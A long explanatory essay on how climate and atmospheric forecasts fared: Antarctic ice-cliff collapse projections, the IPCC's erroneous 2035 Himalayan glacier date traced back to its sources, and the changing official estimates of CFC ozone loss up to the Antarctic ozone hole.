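During the Last Interglacial, 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, the sea was 6 to 9 metres higher than now, although the world was at most about 2°C warmer. In the Pliocene, about three million years ago, the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as today, and some reconstructions put the sea 10 to 30 metres higher. Greenland probably supplied only 1.5 to 2 metres of the Last Interglacial rise, and melting all its ice would raise the sea by only about 7 metres, too little to explain the Pliocene rise. DeConto and Pollard estimated that Antarctica must have supplied 3.6 to 7.4 metres in the Last Interglacial and between 5 and 20 metres in the Pliocene. An earlier version of their model had produced only about 1 metre and 7 metres, respectively.

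DeConto and Pollard added meltwater fracturing and a simple rule for cliffs. Under this rule, cliffs up to 80 m high don't collapse, and taller cliffs retreat faster the higher they are, up to 3 km a year for cliffs of 100 m or more. Nobody knew the right strength for these two processes or for melting by the ocean, so they chose four values for each of the three and ran all 64 combinations. They projected the future using only the combinations that reproduced both warm periods.

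Matching a model to the distant past has an advantage over matching it to recent measurements. Satellites have recorded Antarctic ice loss worth less than a centimetre of sea level, and a model can reproduce that without including the processes that would matter in a much warmer world. But geologists know ancient sea levels only roughly, so the forecast depends on which estimate the modellers aim for.

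The table gives the mean projection for 2100 under RCP8.5, plus or minus one standard deviation. The second column of results includes 3°C of extra ocean warming near West Antarctica, which DeConto and Pollard added because the model otherwise did not reproduce the retreat already under way there.

| Assumed Antarctic share of Pliocene sea level | Combinations kept | Without ocean correction | With ocean correction |
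|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 m | 29 of 64 | 64 ± 49 cm | 79 ± 46 cm |
| 10–20 m | 15 of 64 | 105 ± 30 cm | 114 ± 36 cm |

Using the higher Pliocene range as the target raises the uncorrected projection by about 40 cm. It also makes the projection look more certain, but only because fewer combinations pass. The spread measures how much the surviving versions of one model differ, so it doesn't cover the possibility that cliffs behave differently from the model's rule.

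DeConto and Pollard wrote that their rates of ice loss "should not be viewed as actual predictions" but as possible ranges of behaviour. In their summary, they also forecast a metre of sea-level rise only if emissions continued unabated. With strong emission cuts, the same model projected 11 cm.

### Whether the past requires collapsing cliffs

The older model fell short of ancient sea levels and the new one reached them, which seemed to be good evidence for the new processes. Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice cliff instability* by checking how many versions of the model could match the past with cliff collapse switched off.

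Sixty-four runs were too few to answer that, and each run takes a lot of computing. Edwards and colleagues therefore built an emulator, a statistical model trained on the existing runs that estimates the ice-sheet model's output for untried settings. They compared the emulator's output with the Pliocene, the Last Interglacial and the satellite record, allowing for errors in the ice-sheet model. Of the versions with cliff collapse, 55% matched all three periods, as did 51% of those without it.

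| Antarctic contribution by 2100 under RCP8.5 | With cliff collapse | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 45 cm | 15 cm |
| Median | 79 cm | 21 cm |
| 90% range | 20–157 cm | 9–39 cm |
| Probability of more than 1 m | 36% | Under 5% |

Past sea levels were a weak test of the model because estimates of them vary so widely. Published estimates of Antarctica's contribution to Pliocene sea level range from about −1 to 13 m in one study and from 4 to 24 m in another. Once Edwards and colleagues allowed for model error, they could not rule out any version of the model using the Pliocene estimates. Calibrating with satellite data alone gave almost the same projections as using all three periods.

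In *Studies shed new light on Antarctica's future contribution to sea level rise*, Carbon Brief's report on the reanalysis, McSweeney (2019) wrote that the 2016 figure was probably an "overestimate". That claim needs qualifying, because the median was still 79 cm with cliff collapse and fell to 21 cm only without it, and the reanalysis could neither confirm nor rule out cliff collapse. The reanalysis also inherited most of the 2016 model's limits, because an emulator can only imitate the model it was trained on.

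In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and colleagues lowered their own projection. *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea level rise from Antarctica* gave a median of 34 cm by 2100 under RCP8.5, with a likely range of 20 to 53 cm, compared with 64 to 105 cm in 2016. The team attributed the drop to better physics, a new calibration and a revised simulation of the atmosphere, in which heavy surface melting starts about 25 years later. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore depends heavily on when melting destroys the ice shelves. In the revised model, Antarctica's median contribution still passes one metre, but not until 2125, and reaches 9.6 metres by 2300.

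DeConto and colleagues rejected the conclusion that past ice loss can be explained without collapsing cliffs. They ran their model with 196 combinations of settings, and 109 of these were consistent with the satellite record and with evidence from the Last Interglacial and the Pliocene. None of the versions without cliff collapse and meltwater fracturing lost enough ice to match the Last Interglacial evidence.

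Two choices may explain much of this disagreement. The 2021 team discarded any run outside the likely range of the evidence, while Edwards and colleagues widened the ranges to allow for model error. The 2021 runs also varied only the fracturing and the cliffs, whereas the 2016 runs behind the emulator had also varied ocean melting, up to ten times its standard strength. DeConto and Pollard had found that ocean melting dominated the Last Interglacial retreat, so a model with stronger melting may reproduce that retreat without collapsing cliffs. A mechanism that one model needs to match the past may only be compensating for another error in that model.

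### Removing the ice shelf from Thwaites Glacier

The other approach is to test the mechanism directly. Thwaites Glacier, about 120 km wide, drains central West Antarctica, and its ice shelf is already breaking up. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, removed that shelf instantly in three ice-sheet models and ran each for a century. They used a newer rule for cliff collapse, which Anna Crawford and colleagues had derived from detailed simulations of breaking ice. Under this rule, cliffs below 135 m don't collapse, but above that height the rate of ice loss rises steeply with cliff height and has no upper limit.

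In all three models the front stayed about where it was. The bed there is only about 500 m below sea level, which is why few cliffs reached 135 m. The ice also sped up by as much as 3 km a year and thinned by 100 to 150 m a year near the front.

Morlighem and colleagues then forced the simulated glacier to retreat by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a basin more than 1,000 m deep, and removed its shelf again. The cliffs were now more than 135 m high over large areas. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped, because the forced retreat had already thinned the ice upstream. The cliffs would have had to collapse 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

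Most of the assumptions favoured collapse. Clerc, Minchew and Behn (2019) had already pointed out, in *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves*, that a shelf that vanishes instantly leaves taller cliffs than one that crumbles slowly. The important exception is the rule itself, which its creators regard as conservative.

In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) checked both rules against 15,015 satellite and aircraft measurements of cliff height in Greenland and Antarctica. They found 16 glaciers with cliffs taller than 90 m, and could estimate the rate of collapse at four that were retreating.

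| | Lowest cliff that collapses | Loss from a cliff about 100 m high |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the 2016 forecast | 80 m | 3 km a year |
| Rule in the 2024 Thwaites simulations | 135 m | None |
| Measurements at four glaciers | Well below 135 m | More than three times the 2016 rule |

Real cliffs collapsed much faster than either rule allows. This weakens the 2024 result, because its rule gives a 100 m cliff a collapse rate of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 25. Needell and colleagues still saw no runaway retreat. The tallest cliffs thinned quickly, and the ice behind them was not much thicker, so the collapses did not expose taller cliffs. Four glaciers can't represent a whole ice sheet, and the researchers warn that cliffs could form elsewhere in front of ice that thickens steeply inland.

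*The potential of marine ice cliff instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited* (Sun and Gudmundsson, 2026) tested the 2016 rule at finer resolution. DeConto and Pollard had divided Antarctica into squares 10 km wide, but Sun and Gudmundsson found that results became reliable only with cells smaller than 2 km, which can show the ice thinning just behind a cliff. On the finer grid, fast glaciers began to retreat after losing their shelves, then quickly recovered as the cliffs sank. The rule also produced retreat at some slow-moving fronts where cliffs already exceed 80 m, although no such retreat is happening.

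Fast glaciers stabilised here even under the 2016 rule, which had produced the alarming forecast, so this result lacks the advantage that the 2024 simulations had given the sceptics. But the 2016 rule caps the loss at 3 km a year, while the 2021 revision allowed up to 13 km, which is closer to what Needell and colleagues measured. The two results are also not fully independent, because Gudmundsson co-wrote the 2024 paper and one of its three models was also used here.

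Together, the tests make a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 look much less likely than it did in 2016. Thwaites may still retreat through marine ice-sheet instability, as Morlighem and colleagues stress. *One Antarctic glacier could soon lose mass at the same rate as* (Busch, 2026) describes simulations in which, on the most worrying path, the glacier loses 180 to 200 billion tonnes of ice a year by 2067. That loss alone would raise sea level by about half a millimetre a year.

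### Two ranges in one assessment

In 2021 the IPCC had to decide how to treat ice-cliff collapse, a mechanism that might not exist but would dominate the projected sea-level rise if it did. Its 2007 report had projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm but excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and many readers mistook 59 cm for an upper limit.

For the highest emissions, the sixth assessment's main projection was a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014. This range included only processes assessed with at least medium confidence. The report added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 could not be ruled out. These figures are for total sea level, including the expansion of warming seawater and ice loss from mountain glaciers and Greenland.

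The IPCC calls the second kind of result a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome. It describes such outcomes because the damage would be severe, even though nobody can estimate their probability well. Its assessment presented this one partly as a storyline, a physically consistent sequence of events with no probability attached, in which the Antarctic ice shelves break up early, both kinds of instability set in, and Greenland melts faster than expected. It treated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation similarly.

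The label is slightly misleading because "low-likelihood" suggests a small probability, and IPCC authors are not supposed to give a probability when their confidence is low. More literally, the authors thought 2 m was unlikely but could not say how unlikely.

The figure of nearly 2 m was based mainly on the 2021 version of the ice-cliff model and a survey of experts.

### Asking 22 specialists

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting probability estimates from specialists and testing how far to trust each specialist. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the best-known example for ice sheets in 2019, after questioning 22 specialists at workshops in the United States and Britain in 2018. Bamber's colleagues included Roger Cooke, who devised the scoring method.

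Each expert gave a median and a 5–95% range for how much the ice sheets would add to sea level at different levels of warming. They also gave ranges for test questions about ice sheets. The organisers could look up the answers to these questions, and they used each expert's responses to decide how much weight to give that expert's forecasts.

Each expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below their stated ranges, one above, and the other 18 split evenly around their medians, which earns the top accuracy score of 1. An expert with four answers below, four above and twelve inside scores 0.006, and a typical cut-off of 0.01 would reduce that expert's weight to zero. The informativeness score is lower for experts who play safe by giving very wide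 ranges.

For 5°C of warming, the weighted panel's median estimate was that Greenland and Antarctica would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2°C, the median was 26 cm, and there was a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. After adding the other sources of sea-level rise, Bamber and colleagues put the 95th percentile of the total above 2 m for 5°C of warming, and concluded that planners should consider scenarios that high.

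Expert elicitation is useful here because specialists know what their models omit and planners can't wait for the physics to be worked out. But pooling opinions can't supply the missing physics. In a hypothetical panel, experts with 80% of the weight expect 10 to 50 cm of sea-level rise, while one expert with the other 20% believes in collapsing cliffs and expects 1 to 2 m. If every value within each range is equally likely, the pooled median is 35 cm and the 95th percentile is 175 cm. That high figure depends entirely on one expert's view of a disputed mechanism and has no support if that view is wrong.

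The test questions don't solve this, because they measure how well experts judge their own knowledge of quantities that have been measured, and no one has measured an Antarctic cliff collapsing inland for a century. The panel also met after the 2016 forecast had become famous but before the 2019 reanalysis and the team's own revision in 2021, so many of the experts would have had the ice-cliff model in mind. The IPCC's two sources for the 2 m figure were therefore not independent.

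Edwards and colleagues left studies based only on expert elicitation out of their comparison of projections because they wanted to compare physical models. Yet they used expert judgement to decide how much error to allow in the ice-sheet model. Modellers also choose which processes to include and how fast a cliff may collapse. Elicitation at least makes such judgements explicit and scores the people who make them.

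### What a planner can infer

Under the highest emissions scenario, the IPCC's middle estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 from all sources except Antarctica is about 65 cm. Adding the Antarctic estimates to that figure shows roughly how much the dispute matters for coasts.

| Antarctic estimate for 2100, highest emissions | Antarctica | Total sea-level rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 forecast, higher Pliocene target | 105 cm | 1.7 m |
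| Reanalysis with cliff collapse, median | 79 cm | 1.4 m |
| 2021 revision, median | 34 cm | 1.0 m |
| Reanalysis without cliff collapse, median | 21 cm | 0.9 m |
| IPCC main projection, median | 12 cm | 0.8 m |

Emissions that high now look implausible, so even the lower rows overstate what to expect by 2100. DeConto and colleagues also simulated warming that stops at 3°C, close to the path of current policies. The median Antarctic contribution by 2100 was 15 cm. In about a tenth of the runs, West Antarctica began a major retreat before 2100, which pushed the 90th percentile to 33 cm. The expert panel's 5% chance of more than 178 cm also applies only if the world warms by 5°C, which is above the range for the new high scenario.

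The IPCC's likely range is a reasonable basis for a sea wall that engineers can raise later, provided they remember that there is up to a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside it. For something that nobody can move or raise, such as a nuclear site meant to last beyond 2100, the 2 m outcome is useful as a stress test. The planner can ask what would happen to the site at 2 m and whether a cheap change now, such as a wider foundation or higher ground, would prevent a disaster. The planner can't use the 2 m outcome to calculate an expected loss, because it has no probability. The 2024 Thwaites result makes the extreme case less likely, but the case still belongs in this kind of test, and the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration still calls high-risk scenarios critical for adaptation in low-lying areas.

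The present rate of ice loss is a good predictor of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise until about 2055, whatever happens to emissions, according to research summarised in ICCI's *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (2026). After that the projections diverge. A city can therefore build for the next three decades with fair confidence and set a rate of ice loss that would trigger the next stage of its defences.

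That approach works less well for decisions about emissions, because ice that has begun to retreat may not stop when the warming does. Another study, described in ICCI's *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026), found that 1 to 2°C of warming could commit West Antarctica to eventually losing about 40% of its ice basins, which would raise sea level by roughly 2 m over a period extending far beyond 2100. In the 2021 model, Antarctica adds about 1.5 m to sea level by 2300 if warming stops at 3°C, and 9.6 m under RCP8.5.

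## The 2007 forecast that Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC wrote in its volume on the impacts of climate change that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. No study had estimated that date, and the IPCC disowned the claim in January 2010, after glaciologists had traced it to magazine articles. The IPCC was more careful about ice in 2021, when it left the collapse of ice cliffs out of its main sea-level projection because it had little confidence in that process.

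### Two sentences about the glaciers

The forecast appeared in a short case study near the end of the chapter on Asia. The IPCC (2007) wrote that Himalayan glaciers were retreating faster than any others. It rated the likelihood that they would be gone by 2035 or earlier as "very high" if warming continued at the same pace. In the next sentence, it wrote that "its total area" would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2035, citing a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

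A reader could find mistakes in this forecast without knowing anything about glaciers. The glaciers were predicted to disappear by 2035, but also to shrink to 100,000 km². The preceding paragraph gave their area as three million hectares, or 30,000 km², which is less than a third of the area they were supposed to shrink to. The table cited to show that they were retreating faster than glaciers elsewhere listed only Himalayan glaciers.

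### Following the citation back

The IPCC cited *An Overview of Glaciers, Glacier Retreat, and Subsequent Impacts* (Thomas and Chamling Rai, 2005), which attributed the 2035 date to a 1999 report by a working group of the International Commission for Snow and Ice. The overview also cited a June 1999 *New Scientist* article in which the group's chairman, the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, said that most of the region's glaciers would vanish within 40 years.

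Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) found in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* that Hasnain's 1999 report neither estimated when the glaciers would disappear nor compared them with glaciers elsewhere. The 40-year figure came from an interview with the journalist Fred Pearce, and Hasnain later called the remark speculative, according to Skeptical Science. The claim also lost a geographic limit as it was repeated. The Irish Times' 1999 report on the *New Scientist* article, *Melting glaciers threaten disaster in Nepal*, applied the 40 years only to the central and eastern Himalayas.

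The WWF report can't have been the IPCC authors' only source, because it doesn't contain the figures of 500,000 and 100,000 km². Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, found both of the IPCC's sentences, almost word for word, in an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. An arithmetic mistake shared by the magazine and the IPCC supports their case. Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 metres a year, but both printed 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 years instead of 121. The WWF report had the correct figure.

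The magazine attributed the figures for the shrinking area to the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. In a 1996 paper, Kotlyakov did write that the area would fall from 500,000 to 100,000 km², but by 2350 and for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions.

| Date | Source | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kotlyakov | The world's non-polar glaciers shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2350 |
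| April 1999 | *Down to Earth* | Himalayan glaciers very likely gone by 2035; area shrinks from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2035 |
| June 1999 | *New Scientist* | Most Himalayan glaciers gone within 40 years |
| July 1999 | Hasnain's unpublished report | No date |
| 2005 | WWF | 2035 and "within 40 years"; no areas |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2035, with the areas |

The evidence that 2350 was miscopied as 2035 is strong for the sentence about area, since every other number in it matches Kotlyakov's. It is weaker for the sentence about disappearance, because Hasnain may have arrived at his estimate of about 40 years without reading Kotlyakov.

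The seemingly separate sources for the date by 2005 trace back to remarks by one scientist and a garbled quotation from another. WWF relied on Pearce, and Pearce has said that he had read the *Down to Earth* article.

### What the reviewers caught

The IPCC (2006) record of comments on the second draft includes these exchanges between expert reviewers and the chapter's authors about the glacier section.

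| Comment | Authors' reply | Change in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| David Saltz: the text has just said the glaciers will disappear, so why 100,000 km²? | "Missed to clarify this one" | None |
| Saltz: what does "its" refer to? | "Glaciers" | None |
| Poh Poh Wong: add retreat rates from outside Asia | "Revised the section" | None |
| Hayley Fowler: large glaciers in the Karakoram, to the west, seem to be expanding | Could not get the references | None |
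| Clair Hanson: the section has only one reference | "More references added" | Two references added |

One of the two new references was the WWF report, which RealClimate noted had not appeared in either draft. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author looked for a source to satisfy Hanson's comment and picked one that seemed to fit. They describe this as speculation, but it would explain why the citation doesn't match the text. They also counted eight comments that the authors answered by reporting a revision, but in five of those cases the text stayed the same.

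The experts who commented on this draft noticed bad grammar, a contradiction and missing references, but none of them asked who had calculated the 2035 date. The Indian government came closer when, according to The Hindu, it called a similar sentence about shrinking glacier area in the draft summary for policymakers "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be deleted. The authors deleted that sentence from the summary, but nobody made the same demand of the chapter.

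Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and a lead author of the IPCC's volume on physical science, said he warned colleagues about the date in late 2006, before the report was published (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*). According to a press report quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), Kaser said he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, but Lal denied receiving the letter.

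### Dividing thickness by thinning

A reviewer who knew none of this history could still have tested the date. Dividing a glacier's average thickness by the amount it thins each year gives a rough estimate of how long it would last at the present rate.

Six pages after the 2035 quotation, the WWF report gave figures that could help check it. Dokriani, a small glacier in northern India, averaged 50 metres thick in 1995. It was losing the equivalent of 0.28 metres of water a year, or about 0.31 metres of ice. At that rate it would last about 160 years.

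Kargel, Armstrong and colleagues (2009), in *Complex and shifting Himalayan glacier changes*, did the same for Khumbu Glacier, below Mount Everest, using radar measurements of its depth and satellite images of its surface. The third row of the next table uses their rough assumptions for the whole range.

| | Average thickness | Thinning per year | Time to melt at that rate | Thinning per year needed to vanish by 2035 |
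|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dokriani, from 1995 | 50 m | 0.31 m | 160 years | 1.25 m |
| Khumbu, from 2009 | 175 m | 0.4 m | 440 years | 6.7 m |
| All Himalayan glaciers, from 2009 | 125 m | 0.5 m | 250 years | 4.8 m |

To vanish by 2035, even the thin Dokriani glacier would have had to melt four times as fast as it was, and Khumbu about 17 times as fast. Cogley and colleagues calculated that the whole range would have to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as between 1960 and 1999. These multiples differ partly because nobody knew the total volume of ice well. The IPCC's section gave 12,000 km³ of water stored over 30,000 km². That is an average depth of 400 metres, which would have to shrink by about 14 metres a year to be gone in 28 years.

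The IPCC's table listed how far the glaciers' lower ends had retreated. Retreat is a poor measure of ice loss, because a glacier can thin for decades while its front stays in place, as Khumbu was doing. Still, the table didn't support the 2035 date. At its recent pace of 23 metres a year, the front of the 30-kilometre Gangotri Glacier would take about 1,300 years to reach the top.

The division assumes steady thinning, so it can't predict when a glacier will disappear. Kargel and colleagues thought that Khumbu's thinning might speed up to a metre a year, and that lakes forming on its long lower tongue could destroy most of it by about 2060. They expected the highest ice to survive any plausible warming. The calculation does show how much faster the melting would have to become for the forecast to come true, and someone who forecasts a 25-fold acceleration needs to explain what would cause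 it.

### Exposure and withdrawal

In November 2009, *Science* covered a discussion paper for India's environment ministry that reported no sign of a Himalayan meltdown. Cogley and colleagues thought this paper was wrong too, because it suggested the glaciers were still responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. The following month, Kargel and colleagues prepared a long set of slides because they feared a NASA press conference would repeat errors about the glaciers, some exaggerating the melting and others making the glaciers seem insensitive to climate.

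The *Sunday Times* covered the story in mid-January 2010, and the IPCC (2010) issued a statement on 20 January. Its leaders regretted the "poor application of well-established IPCC procedures" and called the estimates "poorly substantiated", but did not offer better ones. They stood by the assessment's broader conclusion that glacier loss would accelerate during the century and reduce water supplies in regions that depend on meltwater.

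That March, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, for an independent review. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the process successful overall but recommended a stronger management structure, more openness about how the IPCC chooses authors and sources, and a plan for responding quickly to crises. It also called for the IPCC's working groups to describe uncertainty more consistently. It addressed the glacier error more directly by recommending that the editors who oversee the review make sure authors deal with significant comments, and that authors flag sources that have not been peer-reviewed.

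Cogley and colleagues blamed the error on the use of sources that had not been peer-reviewed. IPCC rules allowed such sources if authors checked their quality. A complete ban would have kept the date out, but it would also exclude useful material, such as field measurements published only in government reports. In this case, the WWF report itself contained the evidence against the date. An author who had looked in it for the 500,000 km² figure would have found that the citation was wrong.

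### What the IPCC's name adds to a sentence

An assessment deserves more trust than a single paper because it draws on many studies, reviewers challenge the draft, and the writers state how confident they are. No study supported the 2035 sentence, and the writers left the reviewers' objections unresolved. Its phrase "likelihood ... very high" also mixed the IPCC's two scales, which use "very likely" for probability and "very high" for confidence. Readers still trusted the sentence as much as the rest of the report, and the IPCC's chairman repeated it.

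The glacier science elsewhere in the same assessment was sound. RealClimate (2010) pointed out that the volume on physical science had a 45-page chapter on snow and ice by leading specialists, including Kaser, but the Asia chapter didn't use its projections. The approved summary of the impacts volume projected more floods from Himalayan melt within two to three decades, followed by lower river flows as the glaciers receded. The IPCC (2007) gave that finding medium confidence and did not give a date for the glaciers' disappearance.

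An investigation by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency concluded that the error did not affect the assessment's key findings, which is a fair judgement of the science. Defenders of the IPCC argued that the error was isolated, but the volume's technical summary repeated part of the paragraph. The date also stood for nearly three years, although a glaciologist inside the IPCC knew before publication that it was wrong.

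Some parts of a 938-page volume get closer review than others. Governments argue over every line of the summary for policymakers, while a regional case study may get a dozen comments. Hanson had complained that six pages around the glacier section contained only three references. A striking number that appears only in a lightly reviewed passage, with one citation and no confidence level, is about as reliable as the source it cites.

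### How much ice the Himalayas may lose

Later projections put the ice loss by 2100 at between a third and two-thirds, depending mostly on emissions. The Conversation's *Two thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100* projects a loss of a third to a half if the world cuts emissions, and two-thirds under "business as usual". Kraaijenbrink and colleagues published similar figures in *Nature* in 2017 for the high mountains of Asia, a larger region that includes the Himalayas.

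| Warming or emissions scenario | Ice lost by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C of global warming | 36% |
| RCP4.5 | 49% |
| RCP6.0 | 51% |
| RCP8.5 | 64% |

The two-thirds figure is for RCP8.5, which no longer looks plausible. The middle rows are closest to the 2.5°C to 3°C of warming that researchers now expect, so about half is a better summary. In 2023 the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development projected losses of 30% to 50% by 2100 if global warming stays between 1.5°C and 2°C.

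Glaciers take decades or centuries to adjust to a warmer climate, so the losses would continue after 2100. Zekollari and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *Science*, ran eight glacier models until the ice stopped shrinking. If warming stopped at 2°C, about a quarter of the 2020 ice in the Himalayas and neighbouring ranges would eventually remain.

The 2007 section also warned that the Ganges, Indus and Brahmaputra could become seasonal rivers. Kargel and colleagues estimated that if all Himalayan glaciers thinned by half a metre a year, the shrinking ice would supply about 1.2% of the three rivers' combined flow. Losing that water would have little effect on the rivers as a whole but a much larger one in dry mountain valleys, where people depend on melting ice during the months without rain.

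## The 1974 warning that aerosol gases would destroy the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that the gases in spray cans would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Unlike the 2035 glacier date, the warning came with a calculation that other scientists could check, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause. The official estimates of the damage changed repeatedly over the next ten years, and none of them included the severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

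### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. It is mostly in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The aerosol gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that don't burn and are barely toxic. Companies used them in refrigerators and as propellants, and by 1968 were selling 2.3 billion aerosol cans containing CFCs a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

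Molina and Rowland wanted to know where the gases ended up. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them. They drift upwards for years until, above about 20 km, they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article published in the magazine Resources soon after the warning, gives a figure of about 10,000 ozone molecules destroyed for each chlorine molecule. The cycle pauses when the chlorine becomes part of a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, and ends when that compound sinks and rain removes it.

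The other half of the argument was about how much gas would build up. In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production, and Molina and Rowland calculated that a molecule would last 40 to 150 years. If production stayed constant and molecules lasted 100 years on average, the amount would stop growing only when the air held 100 years' worth, or 20 times the 1974 level. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30 times. Later measurements put the lifetimes of the two main CFCs at about 50 and 100 years, both within the 40 to 150 years they had calculated.

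The warning rested partly on measurements. Other researchers had found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere in roughly the total amount industry had ever made, so nothing seemed to be removing them. Laboratory chemists had measured how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light and how fast most of the reactions run. But nobody had yet detected CFCs, or chlorine from them, in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland also wrote that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew almost nothing about reactions on particles in the stratosphere.

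Molina and Rowland's article gave no percentage for the eventual loss. It compared the chlorine from aerosol gases with a similar quantity of nitrogen oxides from high-flying aircraft, which others had estimated would remove 6% of the ozone. Writers later credited them with forecasting a loss of 7% to 13%, over 15 years according to *Resources* and over 100 years according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). The shorter period is hard to reconcile with a gas that takes many decades to build up.

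### Ten years of changing estimates

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory in 1976 and broadly agreed with it. The table shows how the official estimates then changed. Each is the eventual global average ozone loss if CFC emissions stayed at about their level at the time.

| Year | Source | Estimated loss | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US National Academy of Sciences | About 7% | 2–20% |
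| 1979 | US National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% | 5–28% |
| 1979 | Three British models | 11%, 13% and 16% | 6–22% for one of them |
| 1982 | US National Academy of Sciences | not given | 5–9% |
| 1984 | US National Academy of Sciences | not given | 2–4% |
| 1985 | Six modelling groups | not given | 5–9% |

The figures for 1979 come from the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), and those for 1982 and 1984 from NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, reported the 1985 results and explained why the figures had changed so much. Chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and finding reactions that the models had left out. By 1979, for example, new measurements had made ozone look more sensitive to chlorine and less sensitive to nitrogen oxides.

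The Academy was 95% confident in its 1979 range, but its new estimate five years later lay entirely below it. The modellers had calculated the range from measurement errors in the rates of known reactions, so it did not account for the chance that they had missed some reactions.

British and American scientists disagreed less about the estimates of ozone loss than about whether to believe them. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) describes the British government's report as warning that such estimates were of doubtful significance. The British scientists objected that most models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. They thought a global average was misleading because the loss would vary with latitude and season.

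Observed ozone levels in the northern hemisphere had risen since 1963, for unknown reasons, and the European Commission concluded in 1980 that nothing yet indicated a genuine effect of CFCs. By 1984 the danger appeared smaller, because researchers had realised that rising methane and carbon dioxide would partly offset the ozone loss. In models, some combinations of gases even increased total ozone.

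### The hole over Antarctica

Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had spent years checking readings from its station at Halley Bay, where it had measured ozone since 1957. In October 1984 they found that the spring level was about 40% below normal, a drop unlike anything models had predicted. They published the result in *Nature* in May 1985.

NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values. The agency's software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as a probable error, and NASA scientists were still checking the flagged readings when Farman's paper appeared. They confirmed the hole that August. The extreme values were real in this case, but flagging such values is still sensible, as the Uzbek growth figures in the 2024 income study showed.

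The 40% figure can't be compared directly with the 2% to 20% in the official estimates, because the loss affected one region for a few weeks each spring. A hole the size of today's covers about 5% of the Earth's surface. A 40% loss over that area lowers the world average by only 2% while the hole lasts, and natural swings of up to 5% would hide that change. For ten years scientists had argued about whether the global average would fall by 2% or 16%, while the largest loss was developing in a place that barely affected the average. The British objection to global averages was correct, but it had been used as a reason to doubt the danger.

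Global ozone also fell faster than estimated. In 1976 the Academy expected a 3.5% loss after 50 years, by 2026, but world ozone was already about 4% below its earlier level by the mid-1990s. The comparison is a little unfair to the Academy, because emissions of CFCs and other chlorine compounds grew during the 1980s and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo temporarily made the loss worse. Still, the loss reached the top of the 1984 range within about a decade, although that range was meant to describe the result of a century of emissions.

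### The missing chemistry

Ordinary gas chemistry could not produce the Antarctic ozone hole. The second reaction in Molina and Rowland's cycle needs single oxygen atoms, which are plentiful at 40 km but scarce lower down, where most of the ozone is. The 1985 models therefore showed a loss of more than half of the ozone at 40 km but only 5% to 9% of the total. Over Antarctica, the ozone was disappearing mainly between about 12 and 20 km, in air where most chlorine should have been held in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

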